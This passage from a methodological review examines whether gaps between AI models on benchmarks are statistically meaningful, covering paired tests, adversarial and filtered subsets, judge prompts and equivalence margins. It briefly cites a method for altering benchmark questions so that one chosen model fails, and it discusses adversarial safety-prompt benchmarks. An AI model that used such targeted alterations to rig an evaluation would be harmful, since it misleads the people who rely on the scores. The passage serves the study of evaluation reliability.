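Other recent benchmarks vary widely in how many neighbouring pairs they separate. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which has 413 questions, only 2 of 12 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, while *APEX-Accounting* separated 6 of 8 with about 160 tasks. The difference may come partly from scoring, since the legal benchmark marks each answer as pass or fail and the accounting benchmark gives partial credit.

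### How often an unsupported order is wrong

Reanalyses can show how often a displayed order lacks statistical support, but not how often it is wrong, because nobody knows the true order. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models with true accuracies of 50% and 50.5% answered 500 questions, and the worse model won 43% of the time. The displayed order was therefore right more often than not, even though a test would seldom have supported it.

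Estimating how many pairs of models are ranked in the wrong order requires an assumption about the true gaps between them. If an analyst considers every possible gap equally plausible before seeing the results, the probability that a pair is in the wrong order is about half the two-sided p-value. For Kotawala's four unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro, this gives probabilities of 0.4%, 5%, 29% and 43%, so the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is below one. For each pair of neighbours in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, the probability is roughly between a quarter and a half.

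This assumption probably makes the displayed orders look too reliable. Adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard are likely to be close in true ability, which would bring the chance of a wrong order nearer to 50%. Testing the same models on new questions would give better evidence.

### How often papers report tests

Surveys of published papers suggest that many researchers compare models without any test. Demšar examined the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 papers that compared at least two algorithms. Between 26% and 53% of them, depending on the year, used some procedure to compare the algorithms overall. These figures include papers that only averaged scores or counted wins, so the share that used a significance test was probably lower. Most tests were t-tests on pairs of algorithms, and only a few papers a year used a Bonferroni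 correction.

A 2018 survey found similar gaps in language-processing research published in 2017. Of the 180 long papers with experiments at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 63 (35%) reported statistical significance, and 21 of those did not name the test. Only three of the 110 papers that used several data sets corrected for multiple comparisons. In the association's journal, 18 of 33 experimental papers (55%) reported significance. *evalci* cites the survey as evidence that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests.

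The most recent survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. Their agreement, averaged over all the survey's questions, was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

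The shares from the three surveys do not show that practice has become worse. Demšar counted papers that compare algorithms, while Bean and colleagues counted papers whose main purpose was to introduce a benchmark. The sample used by Bean and colleagues also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends in 2024, the year Miller's guide to error bars appeared.

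## How model order shifts between base and adversarial subsets

Models often rank differently on a benchmark's base and adversarial subsets. The order may change because some models handle difficult questions better than others, or because of chance, the choice of questions, or the scoring.

### Altered questions, filtered questions and separate pools

Some teams alter each base question to make a matched adversarial one. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) took 677 problems from the maths benchmark GSM8K, changed the characters' names in 341 and reformatted the numbers in the other 336, for example turning "60%" into "60 percent". The correct answers stayed the same. Since the two versions differ only in the alteration, a change in model order between them suggests that the alteration hurts one model more than another.

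A matched subset can still be unfair to one model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to alter MMLU questions so that one chosen model fails while the others answer correctly. The chosen model would drop in a ranking based on such questions even if it were generally no less robust than the others.

Other teams keep only the questions that a given model failed. A change in model order may then mean only that the subset contains many of that model's weak points.

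Safety benchmarks often compare two pools of prompts that are not matched one to one. The pools may differ in subject or format as well as difficulty, so a change in model order between them does not show what caused the change.

### Comparing losses question by question

With matched questions, the analyst can test whether two models lose equally. For each question, let a₀ and a₁ be model A's scores on the base and adversarial versions, and b₀ and b₁ model B's scores. The difference in their losses is

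D = (a₀ − a₁) − (b₀ − b₁).

The analyst averages D over all n questions and divides by its standard error:

z = mean of D / (standard deviation of D / √n).

The losses differ significantly if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The standard error is paired, and here it also reflects the correlation between the two versions of a question.

Establishing a reversal between two models requires a significant gap in each subset, with opposite signs. Unequal losses are not enough. This standard is slightly stricter than the crossover test for task families.

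Suppose that Fir scores 82% and Hazel 79% on 1,000 base questions, where only Fir is right on 60 and only Hazel is right on 30. Both models also answer an altered version of each question, and on 200 of these versions exactly one model is right. Across questions, the correlation between the models' gaps on the two versions is 0.3. The table shows four possible results.

| Altered questions: Fir, Hazel | Loss: Fir, Hazel (points) | p-value for unequal losses | p-value for the gap on altered questions | Conclusion |
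|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 69% | 10, 10 | 1.0 | 0.03 | No sign of a change |
| 75%, 68% | 7, 11 | 0.005 | <0.0001 | Fir's lead grows |
| 70%, 71% | 12, 8 | 0.006 | 0.48 | Unequal losses, but no established reversal |
| 70%, 74% | 12, 5 | <0.0001 | 0.005 | Reversal |

In the third result, Hazel moves ahead of Fir, but by too little to show that Hazel is better at the altered questions.

Published studies often use other tests. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) applies McNemar's test to each model separately, comparing its answers to original and reworded questions. Comparing the separate p-values can't show that one model's drop is larger than another's. *Fragile Reasoning* counts "flips", questions that a model answers correctly in the original version and incorrectly in the altered one. This count leaves out questions that change from incorrect to correct, so a model that flips on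 10% of questions and gains another 10% has the same overall accuracy as before.

If a team makes several altered versions of each question, it should average a model's scores over the versions before calculating D. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, averages 20 versions per question for seven small open models. On one task, the smallest Gemma model beat a larger one on the original questions but not on the altered ones. The averaged scores also had much smaller error bars, so the original order may have been due to noise.

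### Floors and ceilings

Gaps in accuracy shrink when all the models score close to 0% or 100%, or close to the score they would get by guessing. Suppose an alteration divides both models' odds of a correct answer by four. Fir would fall from 82% to 53.2% and Hazel from 79% to 48.5%, so the gap would grow from 3 points to about 4.8. If it divided the odds by 100, the models would score about 4.4% and 3.6%, and the gap would be 0.7 points. In both cases, the order stays the same and the models' odds fall by the same factor, but with enough questions the matched test would show that their losses in percentage points differ.

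Models with similar scores near the ceiling of a base subset can differ greatly on adversarial questions. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, includes some with a false premise. In one group of questions, GPT-4.1 scored 97.4% when the premise was valid and 0% when it was false, while GPT-5 scored 96.9% and 85.2%. GPT-4.1's half-point lead on valid premises is weak evidence that it is better at ordinary questions, so the scores suggest that it lost far more accuracy than GPT-5, rather than that the models' order reversed. The two subsets may also test different skills, knowing a fact and noticing a false premise.

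### How often noise alone reorders models

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 51% and 49% on both subsets, with 200 questions in each and independent errors. The better model leads by 4 questions on average in each subset, with a standard deviation of 10 questions, so the worse model scores higher in about a third of samples. The models rank in opposite orders on the two subsets about 42% of the time, although the true gap is the same in both. Even with 2,000 questions per subset, this would happen about 18% of the time.

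Real models' errors are usually correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the worse model would score higher in only about a quarter of 200-question samples.

The more models are compared, the more likely it is that their order will change somewhere. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single change to the prompts, such as added typos or quotation marks, altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A ranking of six models has five neighbouring pairs, and if each pair had an independent 18% chance of swapping through noise, at least one would swap 63% of the time. Even the mildest prompt changes altered the order in about half of the tasks, so much of the 63% may come from pairs that were nearly tied.

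Coding benchmarks have the same problem. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) ranked agents on Terminal-Bench 2 before and after removing tasks that its audit had flagged. With all flagged tasks removed, ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 78.4% to 85.9% but dropped seven places to 12th, only 1.6 points behind the agent in eighth. With only the major-flagged tasks removed, it dropped two places. Removing the same number of tasks at random would show how far an agent typically moves by chance.

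### Random subsets as a reference for tau

Kendall's tau between two rankings should also be compared with the value that noise alone would produce, which depends on the number of questions and on how close the models' scores are. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* instead uses fixed cut-offs, calling two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8.

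The analyst can compare a filtered subset with many random subsets of the same size drawn from the full benchmark, calculating tau between each subset's ranking and the full ranking. The filtering has an unusual effect only if the filtered subset's tau is lower than nearly all of the random subsets' taus. If the base and adversarial subsets share no questions, the analyst can instead pool their questions, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate tau between the two groups' rankings.

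*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used random subsets to check a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Each of its 790 questions has one correct and one incorrect answer. A simple classifier could tell correct answers from incorrect ones 69% of the time without seeing the questions, mainly because the correct answers contained more negations. The team removed the pairs that most reinforced such patterns, which left 476 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%.

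The team then ranked 14 open-weight models on the full benchmark, the cleaned subset and 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The table shows how well the subsets' rankings agreed with the full ranking, using tau and Spearman's rank correlation, a similar measure.

| Subset | Spearman's correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 0.915 | 0.827 |
| Random (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.961 ± 0.034 | 0.910 ± 0.054 |

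Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so a tau of 0.827 means that about eight pairs changed order, compared with about four for a typical random subset. But 8% of the random subsets agreed with the full ranking less than the cleaned one did, so the extra changes could be due to chance. A milder cleaning that kept 536 pairs gave a correlation of 0.976, slightly above the average of 0.964 for random subsets of that size.

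Fixed cut-offs would have been misleading here. If tau is roughly normally distributed across the random subsets, about two in five would fall below 0.9, the cut-off for strict equivalence, even without any filtering.

Tau is also imprecise when there are few models. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), a study of how AI judges respond when challenged, found a tau of 1.00 for six systems, with a bootstrap interval from 0.60 to 1.00. Among six systems, a single swapped pair lowers tau by 0.13.

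The choice of models matters too, because a mix of very weak and very strong models will rank similarly on almost any subset. To account for this, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) resamples the models when it estimates correlations between original and reworked commonsense benchmarks. Namjoo and colleagues resampled the questions and kept the models fixed, so their interval of 0.81 to 0.99 for the cleaned subset applies only to those 14 models.

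Random subsets are less useful as a reference when the adversarial questions are much harder. If all the models score near the floor, the gaps between their scores shrink, and noise can reorder the models more easily than in a random subset. Tau could then be low even if the true order had not changed.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

Filtering the questions can change the models' ranking even if their answers stay the same. Suppose a third invented model, Larch, answers 80% of the 1,000 base questions correctly. The table shows how the three models would score on different selections of these questions.

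| Questions kept | Number | Fir | Hazel | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 82.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Fir was wrong | 180 | 0% | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| Hazel was wrong | 210 | 28.6% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Fir or Hazel, or both, were wrong | 240 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Both Fir and Hazel were wrong | 150 | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |

Fir drops from first place to last if the adversarial subset contains only the questions it failed. Removing the questions that Fir and Hazel both got right preserves Fir's lead of 30 questions over Hazel, but it moves Larch, whose answers were not used in the filtering, from second place to first.

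If Fir failed some questions only by bad luck, running it again would recover part of its score. A new run would not help with lasting weaknesses, which related models may share. ImageNet-A, an image-recognition benchmark, is made up of pictures that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch got only 2.17% of them right. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger models quickly closed the gap between their scores on the two sets.

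Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this bias on 18 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used each model to filter four benchmarks with a method called AFLite. The filtering model turns each question into a list of numbers, from which many simple classifiers try to predict the answer. AFLite removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process with newly trained classifiers.

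The order of the models varied with the filtering model, even when Phang and colleagues ignored models built on the same base as the filter. Models that shared the filter's base fell the most. They dropped several places, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, and none rose. The team had trained the evaluated models separately from the filtering models, so shared weaknesses are a more likely explanation for the drops than bad luck on particular answers.

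Noise probably explains some of the other changes. On MNLI, a benchmark of logical inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but all scored between about 35% and 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores that close, a few answers could move a model several places. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the remaining questions, so some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable answers.

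Recent benchmarks still use models to filter questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 expert-level questions and excluded every candidate question that a leading AI model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). At the benchmark's release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. These scores are low partly because of the filter, and they are a poor basis for ranking the models used in it.

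*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, started from 2,200 candidate questions and shortlisted the 1,013 that at most two of four screening models had answered correctly. This rule capped the four models' average score on the shortlist at 50%, and they averaged 36%. The cap does not apply to models outside the screening. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) similarly left out questions that agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had both solved, which reduced 246 questions to 133. A larger version of the benchmark keeps the easier questions, so users can check whether a change in model order appears only after the filtering.

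Filtering also affects the correlations between models' scores. In the Fir and Hazel example, the correlation falls from 0.72 on the full set to −0.22 when the filter removes the questions that both got right. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, removed questions that three smaller models had all answered correctly. On the remaining questions, the correlation was only 0.07 between two of those models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0.94 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A lower correlation makes the estimated gap between two models less precise, so a filtered benchmark may need more questions than its unfiltered version to separate the models used in the filter.

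Two recent papers tried to rule out filtering bias, but neither check is conclusive. *DRBENCHER* (2026) repeated its filtering with a weaker model and found that 89 of about 113 questions survived both filters. A large overlap is expected because a weaker model fails more questions anyway, and it doesn't show whether the ranking would change. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, compared the average scores of 15 models from the families used in its filtering with those of three models from other families. It attributed the pattern in scores to differences in capability, but comparing averages can't separate bias from ability. A better check would measure whether scores drop more for the models used in the filter than for other models when moving from the unfiltered to the filtered questions.

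Phang and colleagues advise against using the models that helped create an adversarial benchmark to measure its difficulty. The same caution applies to rankings. If a leaderboard includes the filtering models at all, it should mark them clearly.

### Two safety benchmarks with unmatched prompts

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 538 base prompts and 8,877 adversarial prompts in Chinese. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response.

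| Model | Base | Adversarial | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93% | 11.68% | 10.8 | 12.6 |

DeepSeek has the highest unsafe rate on the base prompts, and Kimi has the highest on the adversarial ones. The base rates come from only 18 unsafe responses by DeepSeek and 10 by Kimi. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.18. If DeepSeek also failed on all ten prompts that Kimi failed, the p-value would be 0.008. The published rates alone therefore don't establish that the two models switch order. Kimi's higher rate on the adversarial prompts is based on far more data, although these prompts are not independent because there are 33 for each of 269 underlying risks.

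Which model appears most robust depends on the measure. DeepSeek has the smallest ratio, mainly because its base rate is the highest, but it has the second-largest difference. Yang and colleagues consider the difference a more direct measure than the ratio because the base rates are so low.

They also warn that the two pools are not matched. Nine of their 21 ways of altering prompts work only on statements, so statements make up about 64% of the adversarial prompts but only half of the base prompts. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase comes from the alterations themselves. Other researchers could use the public data to compare only the 12 methods that work on both statements and questions, but they could not easily run the matched test because the release does not identify the base prompt behind each adversarial one.

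*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models on safety prompts from 2024 and on newly generated ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model refused every request. On English prompts, the average score was 0.06 lower for the new set. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

Kimi's score fell by too much to be chance, since the standard error of a score on the 670 new prompts is at most about 0.02. The new set covers 21 risk categories that the old one lacks, but these make up only 6% of the total, so they could lower a score by at most 0.06. Kimi's exact rank is much less certain than the drop in its score, because the models from sixth to tenth place are only 0.04 apart.

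GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets, but on the new set their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Including them makes the ranking look more stable than it is. Tau between the old and new rankings is 0.67 with all 14 models and 0.55 without these two.

On a reasoning benchmark, the same kind of filter can put a model last instead of first. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Claude Opus 5 refused every puzzle in formal notation but accepted some in prose. If evaluators counted refusals as failures, the order of models could change between the formal and prose versions because of refusals rather than reasoning ability. *EnigmaForge* therefore treats the affected scores as lower bounds.

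### The same answers under different judge prompts

When an AI model scores the answers, the order of models can change even if the questions and answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 different prompts. All 12 prompts defined harm the same way, yet the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt.

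The rankings changed much less than the rates. The average tau between two prompts was 0.89, and most reversals involved models in the middle of the ranking. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of the resamples the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not the same with all 12 prompts. Still, changing the prompt usually did not reverse the pair in the original results, where Sonnet had the higher harmful rate with only two of the 12 prompts, by 1.8 and 0.2 points.

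DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with every prompt. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2 as consistently the safest model, but its order relative to GPT-4.1 differed between prompts in about half of the resamples.

Judging errors may also differ between base and adversarial subsets. Yang and colleagues compared seven automated judges with the study's reference labels in seven risk categories. The judges disagreed with the labels more often on adversarial prompts in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. Models could therefore change order between subsets because a judge makes more mistakes on one model's adversarial responses than on another's. As with task families, evaluators can check for this by rescoring the answers, here with several judges and judging prompts.

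## When a gap between closed models should be treated as insignificant

A non-significant gap does not show that two closed models are equally good. An evaluator needs a different test to support that claim.

### Recent comparisons of leading models

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, which engineers wrote for codebases they know well. Each model attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%. The paired 95% interval for the 3.6-point gap runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points (p = 0.20), so Astra could be the better model. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.8 points and a minimum detectable difference of about 7.9 points. Detecting a true gap of 3.6 points with 80% probability would take about 485 tasks.

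The interval is wide partly because the two models do well on different tasks. Their scores correlate at only 0.42 across tasks. On 14 tasks they differ by at least 40 points, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also calculated intervals from the variation between the five runs, which is much smaller. Opus's interval calculated this way (65.4 to 69.2) does not overlap Astra's (62.2 to 65.2). Opus is therefore probably better on these 100 tasks, but the data don't establish that it would be better on new ones.

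Chen and Hayretci place the top 16 of the 27 models on FlavourBench, the cooking benchmark, in one statistical group, with scores from 65.1 to 60.6. Across all 27 models, 101 of the 351 pairs differed significantly.

Closed models can be clearly better than open ones and still be hard to separate from each other. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video generators could continue a scene from a starting image and an instruction. The five closed models scored between 32.4 and 39.8 out of 100 on reasoning, and the six open ones scored between 14.4 and 17.9. In 2,000 resamples of the test cases, no open model ranked above a closed one.

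Among the closed models, only Seedance 2.0 had a fairly stable rank, coming first in 89.3% of the resamples. Wu and colleagues consider its lead fully supported. But another model came first in the other 10.7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, and bootstrapping tends to overstate the certainty of ranks when models are nearly tied. About 6,000 comparisons based on expert ratings also put Seedance first and are better evidence for its lead. The comparison of all the models used only about 80 of the benchmark's 436 cases, so running the closed models on the rest might separate more of them.

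*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks in configuring software for deployment. The tasks fall into 14 families, each with a shared structure, so the paper's sign-flip test flips the signs of all the differences in a family together. This gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns, few enough to check them all. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 102 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 99. A gap at least that large appeared in 9,728 of the patterns, for a p-value of 0.59. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 72 tasks, and just 24 patterns produced a gap at least as large as the one between it and Gemini 3.6 Flash (p = 0.0015). That p-value would fall below even 0.0024, the first and strictest threshold in Holm's correction for all 21 pairs.

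GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 95 tasks. The tie is weak evidence of equal ability, since each model's confidence interval runs from 61.7% to 76.9%. Removing one task with an incomplete description would put DeepSeek ahead.

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs for Political Science Text* (Hilbig, 2026) compared nine models on 34 tasks, such as classifying tweets by their stance towards a politician. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.668 and GPT-5.5 0.660. The interval for the gap of 0.008 runs from −0.008 to 0.024. Like the interval for Opus and Astra, it includes zero, but it also rules out all but small differences.

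### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence margin is the largest gap that would not matter in practice. To show that two models are equivalent, the analyst must rule out larger gaps in both directions. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which regulators also use to check that a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original.

An ordinary test assumes no difference and looks for evidence against that. The equivalence tests assume that one model leads by at least the margin m and look for evidence against that. If d is the observed gap and SE its paired standard error, the two statistics are

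z₁ = (m − d) / SE and z₂ = (m + d) / SE.

The models are equivalent at the 5% level if both statistics exceed 1.645. The two tests don't need a correction, because the analyst must reject both null hypotheses and at most one of them can be true. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and m. Using the 95% interval instead is slightly stricter.

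Suppose a researcher had decided in advance that an F1 difference of 0.03 would not affect the choice of model. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the standard error is about 0.0082, so the two one-sided test statistics are 2.7 and 4.7. Both exceed the 5% critical value of 1.645, and the larger p-value is 0.0035, so the two models are equivalent within that margin.

With a margin of five points, the test statistic is 0.5 for a five-point Opus lead and 3.0 for a five-point Astra lead. The data rule out the Astra lead but not the Opus lead. They don't rule out a tie either, so the comparison is unresolved. A team that already uses Opus can still conclude that Opus is less than five points worse than Astra, which requires only the second test. Medical statisticians call this non-inferiority.

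Showing that two models are equivalent can take more tasks than many benchmarks have. With 100 tasks and the same standard error, two models with identical average scores could be shown to be equivalent only to within about 4.7 points. If two such models were truly equal, a benchmark would need about 275 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points, and about 760 to show it within three.

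A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter, as in the assignment-grading study. Chen and Hayretci's experiment shows other combinations of significance and practical importance. Before training a small open model on the best answers to cooking problems, they set three points as the smallest gain of practical importance. They also trained a control model on the same prompts with mismatched answers, so that it learned only the answer format. The table applies their threshold to three of the results. It also includes pairs from the other benchmarks, with margins of 0.03 and five points for illustration.

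| Comparison | Margin | Gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answers, format only (new problems) | 3 | 13.3 | 6.5 to 20.3 | Different, by more than the margin |
| Format only, untrained (public problems) | 3 | 3.05 | 0.5 to 5.7 | Different, by an uncertain amount |
| Format only, untrained (new problems) | 3 | 0.9 | −4.9 to 6.9 | Unresolved |
| Opus 5.5, Astra | 5 | 3.6 | −1.4 to 9.7 | Unresolved |
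| Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.005 to 0.038 | Different, by an uncertain amount |
| Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 0.008 | −0.008 to 0.024 | Equivalent |

The untrained model and the format-only model differ by 0.9 points on the new problems, with a p-value of 0.79. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of almost five points to a gain of almost seven, so they don't show that format training had no effect.

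### The region of practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis can use the same margin to calculate the probability that the gap is too small to matter. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each gap is before the results are known, and updates it with the data. The range from −m to m is called the region of practical equivalence, and the analyst might call two models equivalent if the gap has at least a 95% probability of being in it.

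The table shows these probabilities for two of the pairs, treating every gap as equally plausible beforehand.

| Pair | Margin | First model leads by more | Inside the region | Second model leads by more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 99.6% | <0.01% |
| Opus 5.5, Astra | 5 points | 31% | 69% | 0.1% |

The conclusions match those of the one-sided tests, but the probabilities are more informative than the label "unresolved". They also depend on the prior. If an analyst expects leading models to be close, and uses a prior for the true gaps centered on zero with a standard deviation of three points, the probability that Opus and Astra are within five points of each other rises from 69% to 93%. Analysts should therefore state the prior and show how the result changes under another reasonable one.

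### Why the margin must come before the results

Almost any pair of models is equivalent within some margin, so choosing the margin after seeing the interval proves very little. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are equivalent within 0.03 but not within 0.02, where the smaller statistic is only 1.5. A researcher who had already seen these results could choose whichever margin gave the conclusion they wanted. Hilbig did not test for equivalence, so the margin of 0.03 only illustrates the method and can't support a formal claim about the two models.

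The margin should depend on the decision that the comparison will inform. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus took a median of 160 steps and 80 minutes per attempt, and Astra took 33 steps and 36 minutes. A team that values speed might decide before testing that a five-point lead would not justify Opus's extra time, while another team might care about a single point. Publishing the interval lets each team apply its own margin.

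Neuhof and Benjamini recommend setting the margin from knowledge of the subject. If it has to come from the scores, they advise choosing it on one part of the data and testing on the other. Their test is for gaps larger than the margin. If the result is not significant, the gap may still be larger than the margin, and only an equivalence test could rule that out.

Models that are equivalent on one benchmark may differ on another. Opus 5.5, Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, another programming benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, scoring and tools, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

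Models with similar averages can also differ on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the nine models on 13 of the political-science tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 had the highest on eight. A researcher with one task in mind should compare the models on that task.

### Problems particular to closed models

Evaluators often publish only average scores for closed models, so readers can't pair the results by question. Treating the scores of Opus and Astra as independent would raise the standard error of their gap from 2.8 to 3.7 points and the minimum detectable difference from 7.9 to 10.4. The larger error makes it harder to show either that the models differ or that they are equivalent, but it doesn't favour either model.

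Scores that companies report for their own models can be biased as well as imprecise, because each company may use different tools and settings. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran all seven models themselves, but each model used its provider's own kind of tools, which could account for part of a gap. They released only 24 of the 100 tasks, to keep the rest out of training data, so outsiders can't repeat the full comparison.

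Each result also describes a model at particular settings. Vrdoljak and colleagues used high or maximum reasoning effort, while Chen and Hayretci used the lowest setting that worked reliably. The two benchmarks could therefore rank the same models differently even if their tasks were equally suitable.

#### Versions that change during a study

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. If an update arrives partway through an evaluation, the model's score is an average over two versions. If the evaluator runs one model before the update and the other afterwards, the gap can be biased in either direction, and adding questions won't remove the bias.

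The FDE-Bench results combine 727 attempts from an earlier round with 225 from a later one. Ding and colleagues did not keep dated versions of the models, so no one can tell whether any of them changed between rounds. Vrdoljak and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting all their runs within ten days. Evaluators can also alternate between models and repeat some questions at the end to check for changes.

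#### Filters and failed calls

Providers' safety filters can raise a model's safety score, as on AIR-BENCH Live, or lower its score on an ability test. If filters block few answers, the evaluator can calculate their largest possible effect. In WorldReasonBench, Microsoft's Azure filter blocked 22 of the 5,969 video pairs that GPT-5.4 was supposed to judge, which could have changed GPT-5.4's rate of agreement with the experts by at most 0.4 percentage points.

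The rule for failed runs could change the gap between Opus and Astra by more than the gap's standard error. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output. This affected 27 runs by Opus, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, two by Grok 4.6 and none by Astra. If the 27 Opus runs had counted as zeros alongside its 500 scored runs, Opus would have scored about 63.9%, almost the same as Astra's 63.7%. That is the worst case, because unfinished work can earn partial credit.

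Dropping unusable answers favours the model that fails most often, if it tends to fail on questions it would have got wrong. Hilbig dropped only 95 of 147,825 answers, so the effect on the main results must be small. But in a separate check with ten texts per prompt, GPT-5.5 gave unusable output for 68% of the texts in one task on protest events. A score based on the remaining 32% would be a poor measure of how useful the model was.

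Chen and Hayretci kept only the problems that every model answered. This avoids unequal failures, but the results apply only to those problems. Claude Fable 5 restricted the selection most. When they left it out and selected again, 71% of the original problems remained, and the other models' scores changed by 0.65 points on average and 1.37 at most. The leader stayed the same, but the top six models are within 1.7 points of each other, so changes of that size could change the order of neighbouring models.

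#### Answers that vary

Random variation between answers widens the interval without favouring either model. Kaplan cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. At 7%, two runs on 1,000 questions would differ on 70 answers. If each difference turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, the gap between the two runs would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. An unchanged model could then score 1.5 points higher or lower on a second run.

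Evaluators can measure how much a model's results vary between runs with what Kaplan calls a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The differences should average close to zero, and their spread shows how much of an apparent gap could be noise. Ding and colleagues ran each model once per item, as did Hilbig, so their results don't directly measure this variation.

### A procedure for reporting a gap

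An evaluator can take the following steps in order:

1. Name the claim and its unit. For a claim that Opus is better than Astra at new programming tasks, the unit is the task, and the five runs on each task count as one averaged score. Set the equivalence margin and the rules for blocked answers and failed calls at the same time, before seeing any results.
2. Pair the data. Run both models on the same questions, in the same period and with comparable settings, and take the difference on each question. If the question-level results are unavailable, use the unpaired standard error and say so.
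3. Cluster related questions, such as those that share a source, passage or template.
4. Correct for all the pairs that the leaderboard displays, including pairs that the accompanying text doesn't discuss. The same correction applies to claims of equivalence.
5. Report the gap, its interval and the minimum detectable difference.
6. Write "different" if the corrected test finds a difference, "equivalent" if the corrected equivalence tests are significant, and "unresolved" if neither is true. If both are true, write "different, but by less than the margin".

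Correcting for all pairs of models can change whether a gap is significant. Vrdoljak and colleagues corrected only for the six comparisons with the leader, although seven models form 21 pairs. Judging by the published intervals, Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 6.5 points over Gemini 3.8 Flash has a p-value of about 0.004 and would still be significant after Holm's correction for all 21 pairs.

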